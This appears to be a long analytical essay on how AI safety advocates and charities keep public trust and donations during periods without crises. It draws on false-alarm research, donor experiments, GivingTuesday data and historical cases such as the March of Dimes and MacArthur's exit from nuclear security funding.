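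In both surveys, people's estimates of how often warnings were false alarms had little or no relation to the actual record. Respondents to the southeastern survey put their area's false-alarm ratio at 39% on average, when the true figure was about 87%. But Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer. A good reputation may therefore make people more forgiving of false alarms, though people who notice fewer of them may trust forecasters more.

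Staying silent has risks too. Lim and colleagues cite research by Ripberger and others in which missed tornadoes, as well as false alarms, lowered trust in the Weather Service.

The evidence makes a false-alarm effect plausible for tornadoes but doesn't establish one. The effect could be stronger for AI. A tornado warning expires within hours, while a warning about advanced AI may stay open for decades. Sheltering from a tornado takes a family a few minutes, but acting on an AI warning could cost companies billions of dollars. That gives those companies and their allies a reason to declare the alarm false, which nobody has with a tornado.

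### When people act on the warning

A warning can also look false because people acted on it. In the late twentieth century, many computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would confuse 2000 with 1900. Programmers worked on the problem for more than a decade, and governments spent billions on repairs. The United States and Russia worked together to stop faulty early-warning systems from causing a nuclear launch. January 1, 2000 passed with little trouble, and the Year 2000 bug became a standard example of needless panic.

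The quiet New Year's Day in 2000 could mean that the danger was imaginary or that the repairs had worked. Sceptics point out that some countries that prepared much less, such as Italy, had few serious failures. Defenders reply that those countries relied less on computers and used software that others had already repaired. Engineers had more direct evidence, because they could set a computer's clock forward, watch a program fail, fix it and test it again. By the end of 1999, governments were fairly confident that there would be no disaster, but the public took longer to be reassured.

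AI developers can collect similar evidence by recording the dangerous behaviour they find in a model and whether it disappears after they make changes. These records would help show later that a warning had been useful. This approach works less well for a catastrophe caused by systems more capable than any that exist now, because nobody can test those systems yet and researchers don't agree on a fix.

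People may also misremember a warning. In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would misuse the model, for example to spread misinformation. Critics now cite the delay as a failed prediction of catastrophe.

### Emails that are always urgent

American political campaigns are an example of permanent urgency. Mathur and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails*, collected more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 campaigns and organisations in the 2020 election cycle. They looked for six tactics for getting people to open a message. Three were outright deceptive, such as a sender line that makes the email look like part of an existing conversation. The typical active sender used these 5% of the time. The other three, which included sensational clickbait, pressured readers or exploited their curiosity,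 and the typical sender used them 37% of the time.

The researchers called manipulation the norm even in the first 100,000 or so emails, which were sent by June 2020, months before the vote, according to MediaPost's *Political Email Campaigns Use 'Devious' Fundraising Tactics, Princeton Study Finds*.

Mathur and colleagues measured how common the tactics are in these emails. They did not study the people who received them, so their results can't show whether the emails led recipients to stop believing the senders or stop giving.

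The popularity of these tactics doesn't show that they work in the long run either. The researchers found that campaigns refined them by testing different versions on different people, but such tests favor the versions people open that week. They would miss a supporter who gets tired of the emails and stops giving six months later.

Some of the harm may fall on other organisations. Senders shared email addresses with one another, violating their own privacy policies, so one sign-up could bring emails from groups the supporter had never contacted. If she starts ignoring all of them, honest campaigns can no longer reach her by email either.

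The researchers also warned about misleading claims that someone will match a donation. This matters for AI safety because MIRI and others have relied heavily on matching offers. A charity that makes such an offer should be able to say who will pay and what will happen to the matching money if nobody else gives.

### Has AI safety cried wolf?

Some people in AI safety worried from the start about a backlash. In mid-2023, soon after the statement on extinction, one researcher cautioned that the campaign might have won over politicians and the press too early. If dangerous AI was more than ten years away, the public would spend the 2020s seeing useful products and some everyday harms, but no catastrophe. By 2028, the warnings might look silly just as the risk was becoming serious, and politicians who had repeated them would be embarrassed.

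Others replied that AI would keep advancing so visibly that few people would dismiss the danger. But impressive products could just as easily reassure people, because most users would find them helpful and see nothing go badly wrong.

At the start of 2025, another writer in the field asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had proved wrong, and found none. The best-known appeals of 2023, including the open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, gave no date for a disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, had said that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so his prediction can't be proved wrong until 2043.

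The search was informal. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them probably agreed with the person asking. It did find some proposals that look worse in hindsight. One report from 2023 recommended strict rules for models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations, although developers had already released models above that level without disaster. Listeners may remember such a proposal as a prediction, although it wasn't one.

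A lack of failed predictions is also only a partial defence. Sceptics can fairly distrust a warning with no date, because it can't be proved wrong. And if people judge AI warnings as they seem to judge tornado warnings, they will rely on a general impression rather than the track record.

The reaction to GPT-5 in August 2025 supports this. David Sacks, the Trump administration's leading adviser on AI, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan said that the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, was "now effectively proven wrong". *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the journalist Garrison Lovely's introduction to his interviews for MIT Technology Review, quotes both men. The backlash came after only one disappointing product, about three years sooner than the 2023 caution suggested.

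In *Bubble Politics*, an essay written after GPT-5's release, Leicht argues that advocates were so exposed because most experts on advanced AI had earned their reputations in politics by correctly predicting faster-than-expected progress. If AI share prices crashed, politicians might conclude that these experts had been wrong all along, even if the technology kept improving. This would especially hurt laws against catastrophic risks, because the case for them often depends on rapid progress. Populists could then dismiss the experts' advice and push for cruder rules.

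Leicht thought it was already too late for advocates to protect themselves by adding qualifications, because politicians keep notes of what people told them and sceptics would treat any sudden doubts as a confession. He advised experts who had staked their reputations on rapid progress to stay out of sight after a crash and return when interest revived.

For his December 2025 article, Lovely interviewed 20 leading figures who study or campaign for AI safety. Most said they now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before. They were relieved to have more time but no less committed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told him that the case "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that even if AGI were 30 years away, many people should be working on it. The interviews do not show whether people outside the movement still believed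 its warnings.

The break-ins of summer 2026 strengthened the advocates' position because they were much closer to what advocates had warned about than anything the public had seen in 2023. They don't show when AGI will arrive, but they make the verdicts of Sacks and Krishnan look premature and weaken the claim that every earlier warning was empty. President Trump still called the new warnings a hoax.

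The 2023 caution remains largely untested, because it was about a world in which AI took a long time to become dangerous, and by 2026 the quiet had lasted only about a year. The crash Leicht described had not come by October 2026 either. An expert who followed his advice after GPT-5 would have missed less than a year of debate, but during that time officials in Washington were saying the danger had been exaggerated.

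Public concern about AI doesn't seem to have fallen. Pew found it almost unchanged between August 2023 and June 2025, and YouGov found it rising in September 2026. A strong cry-wolf effect should have reduced it after more than two years of warnings and no catastrophe. But these polls measured concern about AI, so they could miss a loss of trust in the advocates giving the warnings.

### Forecasts that survive a quiet year

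Some loss of belief after a quiet year is reasonable. Suppose a listener thinks there is an even chance that the yearly risk of an AI disaster is 30% or 3%. A year without a disaster is more likely if the risk is 3%, so the probability that it is 30% should fall:

(0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.97) ≈ 0.42

After three quiet years, the probability would be about 27%. The listener should worry less than before but still has good reason to worry.

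How well a warning survives also depends on its wording. The examples below are invented.

| Warning | After a quiet year |
|---|---|
| "AI will escape human control by 2027." | Fails if the date passes without an escape |
| "AI will soon escape human control." | Can't clearly fail, so sceptics call it untestable |
| "There is a 10% chance of a disaster each year." | Still reasonable, since it implies a 59% chance of five quiet years |
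| "AI agents will handle tasks twice as long by next year." | Test results can confirm or refute it |
| "If a model can copy itself to other computers, its developer should stop and fix it." | Still applies, because it depends on an ability and not a date |

Warnings that depend on AI reaching a certain ability are the safest in a slow year, provided the trigger is sensible. The rules proposed for models above 10²³ calculations set the trigger too low. Short-term predictions are riskier for the forecaster, but they are the only warnings in the table that can build a public record quickly, and they need evidence behind them. In early 2026, a writer for The Argument reviewed predictions about AI from 2025 and found that those based on people's feelings about the technology had done badly.

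Predicted dates are hard to take back. *AI 2027*, a cautionary forecast whose lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, has a year in its title, and many people will treat that year as a deadline whatever the text says about uncertainty. Leicht notes that forecasters behind some of the best-known predictions later said events might take somewhat longer, but that this revision had not reached the public or politicians.

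Some campaigners object to careful wording because politicians seldom act urgently on a message full of qualifications, and many listeners will hear a 10% chance as a promise that nothing will happen. Russell's and Toner's answers suggest that advocates can partly avoid this problem by being blunt about how bad a disaster would be and how many years it would take to prepare, while admitting that nobody knows when it would happen.

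## What keeps donors giving when there is no crisis?

Most ordinary donors keep giving because someone asks them again or they have set up a monthly payment. Extras such as matching offers and thank-you calls have had little or no effect in experiments. Rich donors seem to respond to different things. In 2026, one of AI safety's few public funds closed so that its managers could concentrate on rich donors, although more than 2,000 people had given to it the year before.

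### Matching offers and preset amounts

Matching offers like the ones MIRI relied on make giving cheaper, because a $1 gift can bring the charity $2. They may also reassure people that someone well informed trusts the charity. *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (Karlan and List, 2007) tested matching offers on 50,083 past donors to a liberal American civil liberties group. A third got an ordinary letter, and the rest got the same letter with an offer to add $1, $2 or $3 to each dollar they gave.

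The matching offer raised the share of people who gave within a month from 1.8% to 2.2%. It also raised the amount given per letter by 19%, from $0.81 to $0.97, not counting the matching money. All of this gain came from more people giving, since the average gift was slightly smaller. The evidence is stronger for the rise in donors than for the rise in the amount given, because chance alone would produce a gap in the amount that large about one time in twenty.

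Matching each donated dollar with two or three dollars worked no better than matching it with one. If donors had been responding to the lower price of giving, the larger matches should have done better, so the reassurance probably mattered more. Some charities still advertise larger multiples, of up to five on GivingTuesday in 2025, according to PBS's *GivingTuesday marks one of the biggest fundraising days of the year*.

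The experiment is weak evidence about how donors behave in a quiet year. The letter was about nominations to the Supreme Court, a pressing issue that month, so Karlan and List measured what a match adds to a topical appeal. The match also raised revenue only in states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004, where revenue per letter rose by 55%. A later study, *Small matches and charitable giving* (Karlan, List and Shafir, 2011), tested matching in letters to nearly 20,000 past donors to a charity and found only weak evidence that it works. Active supporters tended to respond to the offer, but lapsed donors ignored it or gave less. A match may therefore be a poor way to win back people who stopped giving when a crisis ended.

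A match also achieves less than it seems to if the large donor would have given the money anyway. Counting the matching dollars, each letter with a one-for-one offer brought in $1.87, or $1.06 more than an ordinary letter. If the large donor would have given regardless, the offer was responsible for only 12 cents of that $1.06. A charity could instead announce that the large donor has already given. Karlan and List describe an experiment with 3,000 letters to supporters of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, in which such an announcement worked well and a one-for-one match worked less well, though the numbers were too small to be sure.

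Preset donations rely on people's tendency to accept whatever amount is already filled in. Altmann, Falk and colleagues (2019), in *Defaults and Donations*, varied the preset amount on an online fundraising platform. In every version, the most common gift was the preset one, but total donations did not change because the preset led some people to give more and others to give less. The platform also invited donors to add a contribution to the platform itself, and a higher preset for that contribution raised more money. An AI safety charity that raises its preset donation will probably change the size of its typical gift without changing its income.

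### Reminders, deadlines and thank-you calls

Reminders are meant for people who are willing to give but forget. *The hidden costs of nudging* (Damgaard and Gravert, 2016) describes two experiments with the Danish aid charity DanChurchAid. In 2013 the charity emailed 17,391 past donors and assigned half of them to get a reminder a week later if they had neither given nor unsubscribed. In 2015 it emailed about 43,500 people and varied what it told them about future messages.

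| What past donors received | Gave | Unsubscribed |
|---|---|---|
| 2013: one email | 0.35% | 2.14% |
| 2013: one email and a reminder | 0.53% | 3.67% |
| 2015: told to expect an email about once a month | 0.65% | 0.49% |
| 2015: told to expect one email in the next three months | 0.67% | 0.30% |
| 2015: told that the next email would include a matching offer | 0.65% | 0.36% |

The reminder brought in 16 more donors but also led 132 more people to unsubscribe, about eight for each extra gift. The rise in gifts could be luck, since one that large would happen by chance about one time in fifteen, but the rise in unsubscribes is clear. People who left the list gave much less afterwards. Allowing for that loss, Damgaard and Gravert estimated that a reminder earned the charity only about $0.18 per person.

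The 2015 results suggest that promising fewer emails is a cheap way to keep people subscribed. Unsubscriptions fell by more than a third when people learned that they would get only one email in three months, and just as many of them gave. The charity would still lose whatever the missing emails might have raised. That loss is probably smaller for an AI safety group in a quiet year, when it has less news to send.

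The 2013 emails also had a deadline. An anonymous donor would add 10 kroner, about $1.80, for each person who gave within ten days. Donors gave on the day an email arrived or the day after, and hardly gave at all after that unless they got a reminder. In the experiment by Karlan and colleagues, the matching offer raised giving across the full sample only after its deadline had passed, the opposite of what a fundraiser would expect.

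Deadlines set by someone other than the charity seem to matter more. American donors rushed to beat a tax deadline after the 2004 tsunami, and about a third of all charitable giving in the United States happens in December, according to Marketplace's *The economy matters for Giving Tuesday, too* (2026). The tax year ends that month, but Christmas and many charity appeals also fall in December, so the deadline can't be the only reason people give then.

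Few first-time donors give again, and Samek and Longfield (2023) found in *Do Thank-You Calls Increase Charitable Giving?* that thank-you calls had no effect on whether they did. The experiment included over half a million new donors to public television stations and a national non-profit, with the recipients of calls chosen at random. Donors who feel appreciated should be more likely to give again, and fundraising professionals had predicted that the calls would increase donor retention by about 80%. For a charity that keeps 14% of its first-time donors, that would mean keeping 25%. The sample was large enough to rule out anything close to that increase.

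The trials show how wrong experienced fundraisers can be about their own methods. A small AI safety group has even less experience to go on, and thank-you calls take staff time it could use elsewhere. But the trials tested phone calls, so they don't show that a charity can stop thanking people.

### Monthly gifts and pledges

Monthly giving is the method best suited to a period of low attention because the payments continue until the donor cancels them, whether or not the cause is in the news. Other donors have to act each time they give.

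Grunewald, Oslislo and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Charitable Giving*, studied 7.6 million payments by more than 127,000 regular donors to an international charity in Germany between 2018 and 2023. The average donor gave €16.39 a month for 7.5 years, or about €1,475 in total. If the same share of donors left every year, a stay of that length would mean an annual retention rate of about 87%. That matches the American figure for frequent donors, and both probably overstate how many new monthly donors stay.

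The charity sent these donors letters asking them either to increase their monthly payment or to make a single extra gift, often for a humanitarian emergency. A request for an increase raised the average payment by €0.19 a month. Because so many donors stayed for so long, Grunewald and colleagues valued that gain at nearly €2 million for each yearly campaign.

When donors had been asked for a single gift in the previous one to four months, a request to increase their payments was 32% less effective. People who had given in response to the earlier appeal increased their payments almost four times as much as people who had not received it. But many more people had ignored the appeal, and they increased their payments less than half as much as those who had not received it. Grunewald and colleagues argue that giving strengthens people's sense of themselves as generous, while turning down a request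 weakens it. The negative effect faded within about 90 days, so they recommend leaving at least three months between the two requests.

The charity sent the letters at different times for administrative reasons, not at random, so the evidence is less secure than an experiment's. If the finding holds elsewhere, an AI safety group that asked its monthly donors for emergency money after an incident would raise less from a request for larger monthly payments a few weeks later. It could avoid most of the loss by waiting longer, or by making the later request only to those who had answered the emergency appeal.

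People who pledge may enjoy feeling generous as soon as they promise, even though they pay later. In one experiment, letting people decide now to give later produced 50% more donations. But many pledges go unpaid, and charities can seldom do much about it.

Giving What We Can, an organisation that promotes effective giving, asks for a far larger promise: at least 10% of income, usually until retirement. Its members pledge publicly, which should make the promise more awkward to abandon. The pledge can keep someone giving through a quiet period, but the money may not stay in AI safety, because members choose which effective charities to support and can change their choice every year.

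### What works on large donors

Most of these experiments reveal little about the people who fund most AI safety work. Karlan and List left out anyone who had ever given their charity more than $1,000. Among the donors they included, matching worked better on people whose gifts had been below the median of $35.

Large and small donors can react to the same letter in opposite ways. In an experiment that Dean Karlan and Daniel Wood published in 2017, a charity added scientific evidence of its impact to a letter about one person it had helped. The evidence made no difference overall, but among recent donors it made those who had given larger sums more likely to give again and those who had given smaller sums less likely. Karlan and Wood argued that larger donors care more about results, while smaller donors give for the good feeling, which statistics can spoil.

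Control over the money may also matter to rich donors. Judd Kessler, Katherine Milkman and Yiwei Zhang reported in 2019 that rich and powerful alumni of an Ivy League university gave much more when the university offered them a sense of agency over how it would use their gifts. They were no more likely to give, but those who did gave larger amounts. The offer had no such effect on other alumni. The finding may not apply to someone deciding how to spend $10 million on AI safety, who will have advisers and much more information than alumni answering a university's routine request.

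AI safety funders already offer large donors evidence and control. Longview has private funds for people giving over $100,000. It reports on these funds directly to the donors, which lets it support confidential or riskier projects. It also designs personal giving strategies and gives donors access to its grantmakers.

Large donors make matching offers to one another too. According to Manifund, Tallinn tentatively promised $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons if other funders also gave $10 million. The round grew well beyond $20 million. Tallinn's condition may have helped, but the other funders also had their own reasons to give more that year. Matching offers are at least easier to believe between people who know one another than in a letter to strangers.

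### Why the Emerging Challenges Fund closed

Longview started the Emerging Challenges Fund in August 2022 so that anyone could support work on extreme risks from AI, engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Donors' money went into a common pool, and Longview's staff chose the grants.

In November 2025, two weeks before GivingTuesday, Longview appealed for donations in a post called *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025). The fund had received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors that year, an average of about $690 each. Longview offered donors convenience and did not mention an emergency. It said its experts would follow the risks, find funding gaps and act within days if necessary, so donors would not have to study each organisation's budget and track record.

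Longview Philanthropy was closing its Emerging Challenges Fund by September 2026. The announcement page, *Emerging Challenges Fund*, explains that a public fund covering several causes "requires sustained time and attention", while Longview's comparative advantage is advising major donors. A shortage of small donors doesn't seem to have been the problem. The fund granted a little over $3.5 million in its four years, or roughly $0.9 million a year, so the $1.5 million it took in during 2025, a year of low public attention to AI danger, was well above its usual level.

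Longview's reason makes sense from its own point of view. It directed over $75 million in 2025, about 50 times what the fund's donors gave. One new client giving $1.5 million a year would replace the donations of all 2,171 donors and need only one report.

The fund's closure is a bigger loss to the field than the $1.5 million alone. Some donors had set up recurring payments through Giving What We Can, which handled the fund's donations and is contacting them about next steps. These donors are the most likely to keep giving through a quiet period, and each now has to decide again whether and where to give. Longview points them to Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund, which covers the same risks, but says it has not evaluated that fund in depth.

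People with less to give have few funds to choose from. Seven of the 13 funders in Manifund's November 2026 bulletin accept donations, but some seek large ones. Coefficient Giving seeks people who give more than $250,000 a year, Longview's private funds start at $100,000, and Lightcone Commons hopes for donors who might give at least $50,000 in a round. Options for smaller donors include the Transformative AI Fund, Manifund's own platform, and giving directly to research and campaign groups.

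### GivingTuesday

GivingTuesday is the largest attempt to use a date alone as a reason to give. The 92nd Street Y, a community centre in New York, started it as a hashtag in 2012. It falls on the Tuesday after Thanksgiving, which its founders chose to benefit from the attention that Black Friday and Cyber Monday already attract, according to the Johnson Center, a philanthropy research centre. In The Independent's *Americans gave $4B on GivingTuesday 2025 as donations and volunteering gain big* (2025), the event's chief data officer described it as a chance to help "in a moment of celebration as opposed to crisis".

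Americans gave an estimated $4.4 billion on GivingTuesday in 2026, 9% more than in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Americans gave $4.4 billion on GivingTuesday as participation rose from last year* (2026). The number of people giving money rose by only 4%, to almost 20 million, so more than half of the growth came from larger gifts. In 2025, the total grew by 13% and the number of donors by 3%, according to GivingTuesday's *Generosity Sweeps the Globe* (2025). The organisation that runs the event produced all these estimates.

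Part of the growth in 2026 came from money that people had already set aside for charity. Donations from donor-advised funds rose by 44%. Donors get a tax deduction when they pay money into these accounts and choose the charity later. In eJewishPhilanthropy's *Giving USA report shows donors gave U.S. charities $617 billion in 2025* (2026), the researcher Jon Bergdoll says that some of the increase in giving in 2025 was probably a response to coming tax changes, and that most of that money would go into such accounts and foundations for later use. Some of it may have reached charities on GivingTuesday a year later. Those charities gained, but the donors had given up the money before that day.

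GivingTuesday's supporters say that it generates new giving. Dubins (2019), in *Does GivingTuesday = More Giving or Different Giving?*, used records from 992 charities to follow donors after their first GivingTuesday gift. These donors gave more that year, both during the week of the event and on other days, and more again in late December the next year. Donors who had never taken part gave less on ordinary days after their first year.

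This is weak evidence. People who were already becoming keener on a charity would be more likely to join its GivingTuesday campaign, and they would have given more anyway. Dubins measured giving from the first GivingTuesday gift for one group and from the first gift of any kind for the other, even though giving usually drops after a first gift. He could not tell from his records whether donors gave less to other charities as a result. He had also done paid work for GivingTuesday.

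Software companies make a similar case with even less evidence. Neon One's *Is GivingTuesday Worth It?* (2026) reports that 48% of people who gave on GivingTuesday in 2024 gave again before the end of the year, and concludes that the event doesn't take money from December. But those donors might have given even more in December without it. Only a comparison with similar people who received no GivingTuesday appeal could show whether they would have. Vance-McMullen registered a small online experiment of this kind with 480 participants, *Does Giving Tuesday Lift or Shift Year-end Charitable Giving?* (2018), but the registry lists no results.

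Whether a gift is new money for charity as a whole matters less to a single AI safety group, which still gains if the money would otherwise have gone to an animal shelter. The group gains nothing, however, if its own supporter would have made the same gift on 30 December. New monthly donors would be the most valuable result, and the signs there are good. New recurring donations on the fundraising website GoFundMe rose by 20% on GivingTuesday in 2025, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

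Charities also face heavy competition on GivingTuesday. Customers of one software company, Bloomerang, sent more than 19 million emails on the day in 2026. The Los Angeles Times reported that Dream Youth Clinic, a small medical charity near Oakland, raised about a fifth of its $15,000 year-end goal and treats the day as the start of a longer campaign. Small gifts were weak that December. Houston Food Bank told Marketplace that its mail donations, mostly of $100 or less, were doing worse than before while major gifts were growing.

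### A reason to give this December

A year-end appeal has to explain why someone should give now and not next year. The usual reason is tax, but that applies equally to every charity. An appeal from Balsa Research, a small group that wants to change American shipping law, shows how an organisation with an obscure cause can give a better one. Its founder, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), published it on GivingTuesday on his blog, which is mainly about AI. He is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, so many of his readers might fund AI safety.

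Balsa opposes the Jones Act, a century-old law that restricts shipping between American ports. In March 2026 the government suspended the law for petroleum products in response to the war with Iran, and the suspension is due to end in February 2027. For the first time in decades, analysts can see what happens when foreign tankers are free to compete. Balsa argues that donations are worth more than usual while it can collect this evidence and the issue has attention. The war created the opportunity, but Balsa asks donors to pay for research rather than relief, and it doesn't warn of disaster if they refuse.

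The appeal is also specific about money. With $250,000, Balsa could continue much as it is and hire an editor. With $650,000, it could grow as fast as it thinks realistic over a year. Balsa lists the cost of each new post, such as about $150,000 for a national security analyst. It also admits spending around $60,000 on two teams of academics who have produced no meaningful results so far. Larger donors, who seem to care more about evidence, may find this reassuring, though some smaller donors may not.

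An AI safety group could write the same kind of appeal in a year without incidents. The appeal would need a real opportunity with a deadline, such as a bill due for a vote or a researcher who will take another job if the group can't make an offer by March.

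## What happened to other causes when their threat receded?

Each of the four causes below lost support, but the danger had clearly shrunk for only two of them. A vaccine ended polio epidemics in the United States, and the end of the Cold War made a nuclear war between the superpowers much less likely. By contrast, the largest private funder of work on nuclear weapons stopped funding it while relations between the nuclear powers were getting worse. Governments also gave far less for pandemic preparedness than experts had asked for, even though the world had just been through COVID-19.

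### The March of Dimes after the polio vaccine

President Franklin Roosevelt created the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio, which crippled thousands of people, mostly children, in summer outbreaks. The foundation later took the name of its yearly appeal, the March of Dimes. Most of its money came in small gifts from tens of millions of people. According to PBS's *The Polio Crusade*, the foundation received nearly half of all American donations to health charities in 1954, though heart disease, cancer and tuberculosis were greater threats to public health.

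The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis paid for Jonas Salk's work on a polio vaccine, and its president, Basil O'Connor, saw as early as 1951 that success could make the foundation obsolete. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) draws on the foundation's archives to describe how he prepared. In early 1954, Gallup asked 2,000 Americans whether they would support the foundation if it took on other health problems. Columbia University researchers interviewed 234 leaders of its local chapters and 1,000 members of the public about their loyalty to it. The results suggested that the foundation could probably expand into other diseases.

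Donors were less loyal than the surveys implied. In April 1955 researchers announced that Salk's vaccine was safe and effective. Donations then fell sharply and kept falling for ten years. Donors had given over $64 million in 1954, but the foundation's total revenue in 1958 was $35 million. When people answered the surveys, they were still afraid of polio, and telling an interviewer that they would support other work did not commit them to donating.

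The foundation's costs didn't fall as quickly as its income. The vaccine protected children from polio but did nothing for people who already had it, and the foundation had promised to help pay for their care. By 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million. O'Connor ended the aid to patients in 1960, which upset many volunteers. Headquarters also merged chapters to save money, and more volunteers left than it had expected.

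In July 1958 O'Connor had announced a new programme covering arthritis, birth defects, other viral diseases and disorders of the nervous system. He described the foundation as a "flexible force" that could take on new health problems. The public didn't respond. People thought of arthritis as an unavoidable part of old age, and they knew little about birth defects because families often kept affected children out of sight.

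The foundation handed its arthritis work to another charity in 1964 and concentrated on birth defects. Its 1965 campaign brought the first rise in donations in a decade. Baghdady and Maddock credit the narrower mission, but the foundation also trained its volunteers better and expanded its public education. Virginia Apgar, the doctor who devised the standard health score for newborns, had been travelling the country for several years to explain birth defects. It is hard to tell which change mattered most.

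Donations to the March of Dimes didn't return to their 1954 level until the 1980s, when the same sum bought at most a third as much. The charity survived, but it never regained the prominence it had when it was fighting polio.

David Sills, a Columbia sociologist, studied the foundation's volunteers in *The Volunteers* (1957), published before O'Connor announced the new mission. He argued that an organisation can outlive its original goal by adopting another. e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* presents the book as a study of the lasting problem of what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion once they have done the job they joined to do.

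The foundation's later history partly supports him. Many chapters still thought of themselves as "the Polio Foundation", and an abstract mission did little to change that. They were much keener on a network of treatment centres in local hospitals, because it gave them practical work like they had once done for polio patients. Hundreds of chapters pooled scarce funds to set up the centres, and by late 1964 the foundation supported 51 for birth defects and 27 for arthritis.

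### Peace groups after the Cold War

The American peace movement grew quickly in the early 1980s, when the nuclear freeze campaign called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop adding to their nuclear arsenals. The movement was shrinking before the Cold War ended. A national directory listed 8,800 peace groups in 1986 and 7,700 in 1987.

*American Peace Movement Organizations* (Colwell and Bond, 1994) reported on 411 groups from the directory that answered a survey in 1988. The researchers tried to contact all of them again in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. By then, 57 had closed or stopped working for peace, and another 33 had apparently disappeared.

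| | Budget of $30,000 or more | Smaller or unknown budget |
|---|---|---|
| Groups surveyed in 1988 | 272 | 139 |
| Gone by 1992 | 39 (14%) | 51 (37%) |
| Median members, 1988 | 1,500 | 63 |
| Median members, 1992 | 1,000 | 45 |
| Median yearly spending, 1988 | $85,000 | $6,250 |
| Median yearly spending, 1992 | $110,700 | $2,800 |

Of the peace groups surveyed, 22% closed or disappeared within four years, but the share across the whole movement was probably higher. The researchers had deliberately included many richer groups, which were less likely to close, even though groups with smaller or unknown budgets outnumbered them in the directory by about 15 to one. If the groups that answered were typical, about 35% of all American peace groups closed or disappeared in those four years.

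The rise in spending among the richer groups doesn't show that the typical group was growing. Prices rose by almost a fifth over the four years, and median spending would also have risen if the poorest of these groups were the most likely to close.

Two of the researchers, Bob Edwards and Sam Marullo, used the survey to study which groups had closed (1995). Colwell and Bond summarise their findings. Groups were more likely to close if they were small, lacked public legitimacy, or were past their first enthusiasm but not yet well established. Among small local and regional groups, those that closed tended to lack a basic level of organisation and money. National groups did better if they worked on peace in general and avoided associations that could damage their reputation.

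A broad focus probably helps when existing supporters see the new work as part of the cause they joined. A national group that worked on peace in general could move from Soviet missiles to the Gulf War and still appeal to the same supporters. The March of Dimes, however, had asked people who feared polio to care about arthritis, and it recovered only after narrowing its mission.

The surviving peace groups also had different priorities. Among the richer groups, the share naming environmental protection as a major goal rose from 21% to 40%, and the share naming social justice rose from 55% to 71%. The share trying to improve Americans' view of the Soviet Union or its people fell from 35% to 18%. Some of this shift may have happened because groups with narrow goals closed, not because the others changed their goals.

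*Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction*, which draws on the same surveys, found that groups moved from messages about the two superpowers, such as the freeze, to messages about international cooperation. The researchers argued that the newer, more complex messages helped keep committed activists but were less suited to attracting the general public. A group that adapts its message to the few people who remain may therefore find it harder to grow when public interest returns.

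### Nuclear security after MacArthur

The MacArthur Foundation, a large private foundation, spent $460 million on nuclear security over three decades and another $100 million between 2015 and 2020, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*. It paid for research, policy advice and unofficial talks that few other donors supported. In 2021 it announced that it would leave the field after a final $30 million in grants, which ended in 2023.

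In *hard choices and inspiring creativity*, MacArthur Foundation staff explained that they could not see how the programme would achieve its ambitious goals in the time allotted. The foundation didn't claim that the danger had passed. The arms control expert Michael Krepon thought the timing was bad. In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, he pointed to worsening relations between Washington, Beijing and Moscow and to four pairs of nuclear-armed rivals, a number he called unprecedented.

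Estimates of the loss differ. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) put private funding for nuclear issues at about $47 million a year, of which MacArthur had provided about $15 million, or nearly a third. A post on an effective altruism forum, *Here’s the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*, gives a larger loss, with yearly funding falling 40%, from $50 million to $30 million.

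The net loss was probably smaller than either figure, because Longview was starting its own nuclear programme. Toma expected Longview to give around $10 million a year, leaving a gap of about $5 million from 2024. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, also thought the shortfall was smaller than some press reports suggested. But its view doesn't independently confirm Toma's estimate, because a Founders Pledge fund had helped pay for her report.

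Even a small shortfall in total funding could do a lot of damage, because several organisations had few other large funders. Toma warned of a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". Grantees told Inside Philanthropy for *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding* that nuclear security faced the most acute problems of the several large programmes MacArthur was closing at about the same time. In Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, one long-standing grantee argued that MacArthur's willingness to fund the same difficult problem for many years had made a huge difference.

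Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, while MacArthur was still making its last nuclear grants. The invasion put nuclear war back in the news, and Toma counted it among five developments since 2015 that had made nuclear war more likely, but MacArthur still left the field. Once a foundation has told its grantees it is leaving and reassigned its staff, a surge of public attention may come too late to reverse the decision.

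Some replacement money came in April 2025, when a group of funders promised up to $10.2 million for a joint fund (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation*, 2025). Carnegie, which had funded nuclear work for many years, offered up to $4 million of it over two years. The other named members were Longview, Founders Pledge and PAX sapiens.

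The fund's first call for proposals drew nearly 500 applications. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists the 12 winners, which shared $5.44 million. The winning projects included a study of how to check that no country has put nuclear weapons in space and an open-source estimate of China's nuclear programme. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, the members chose from over $68 million of promising proposals, so the grants covered about 8% of that amount. The members held a second call in May 2026.

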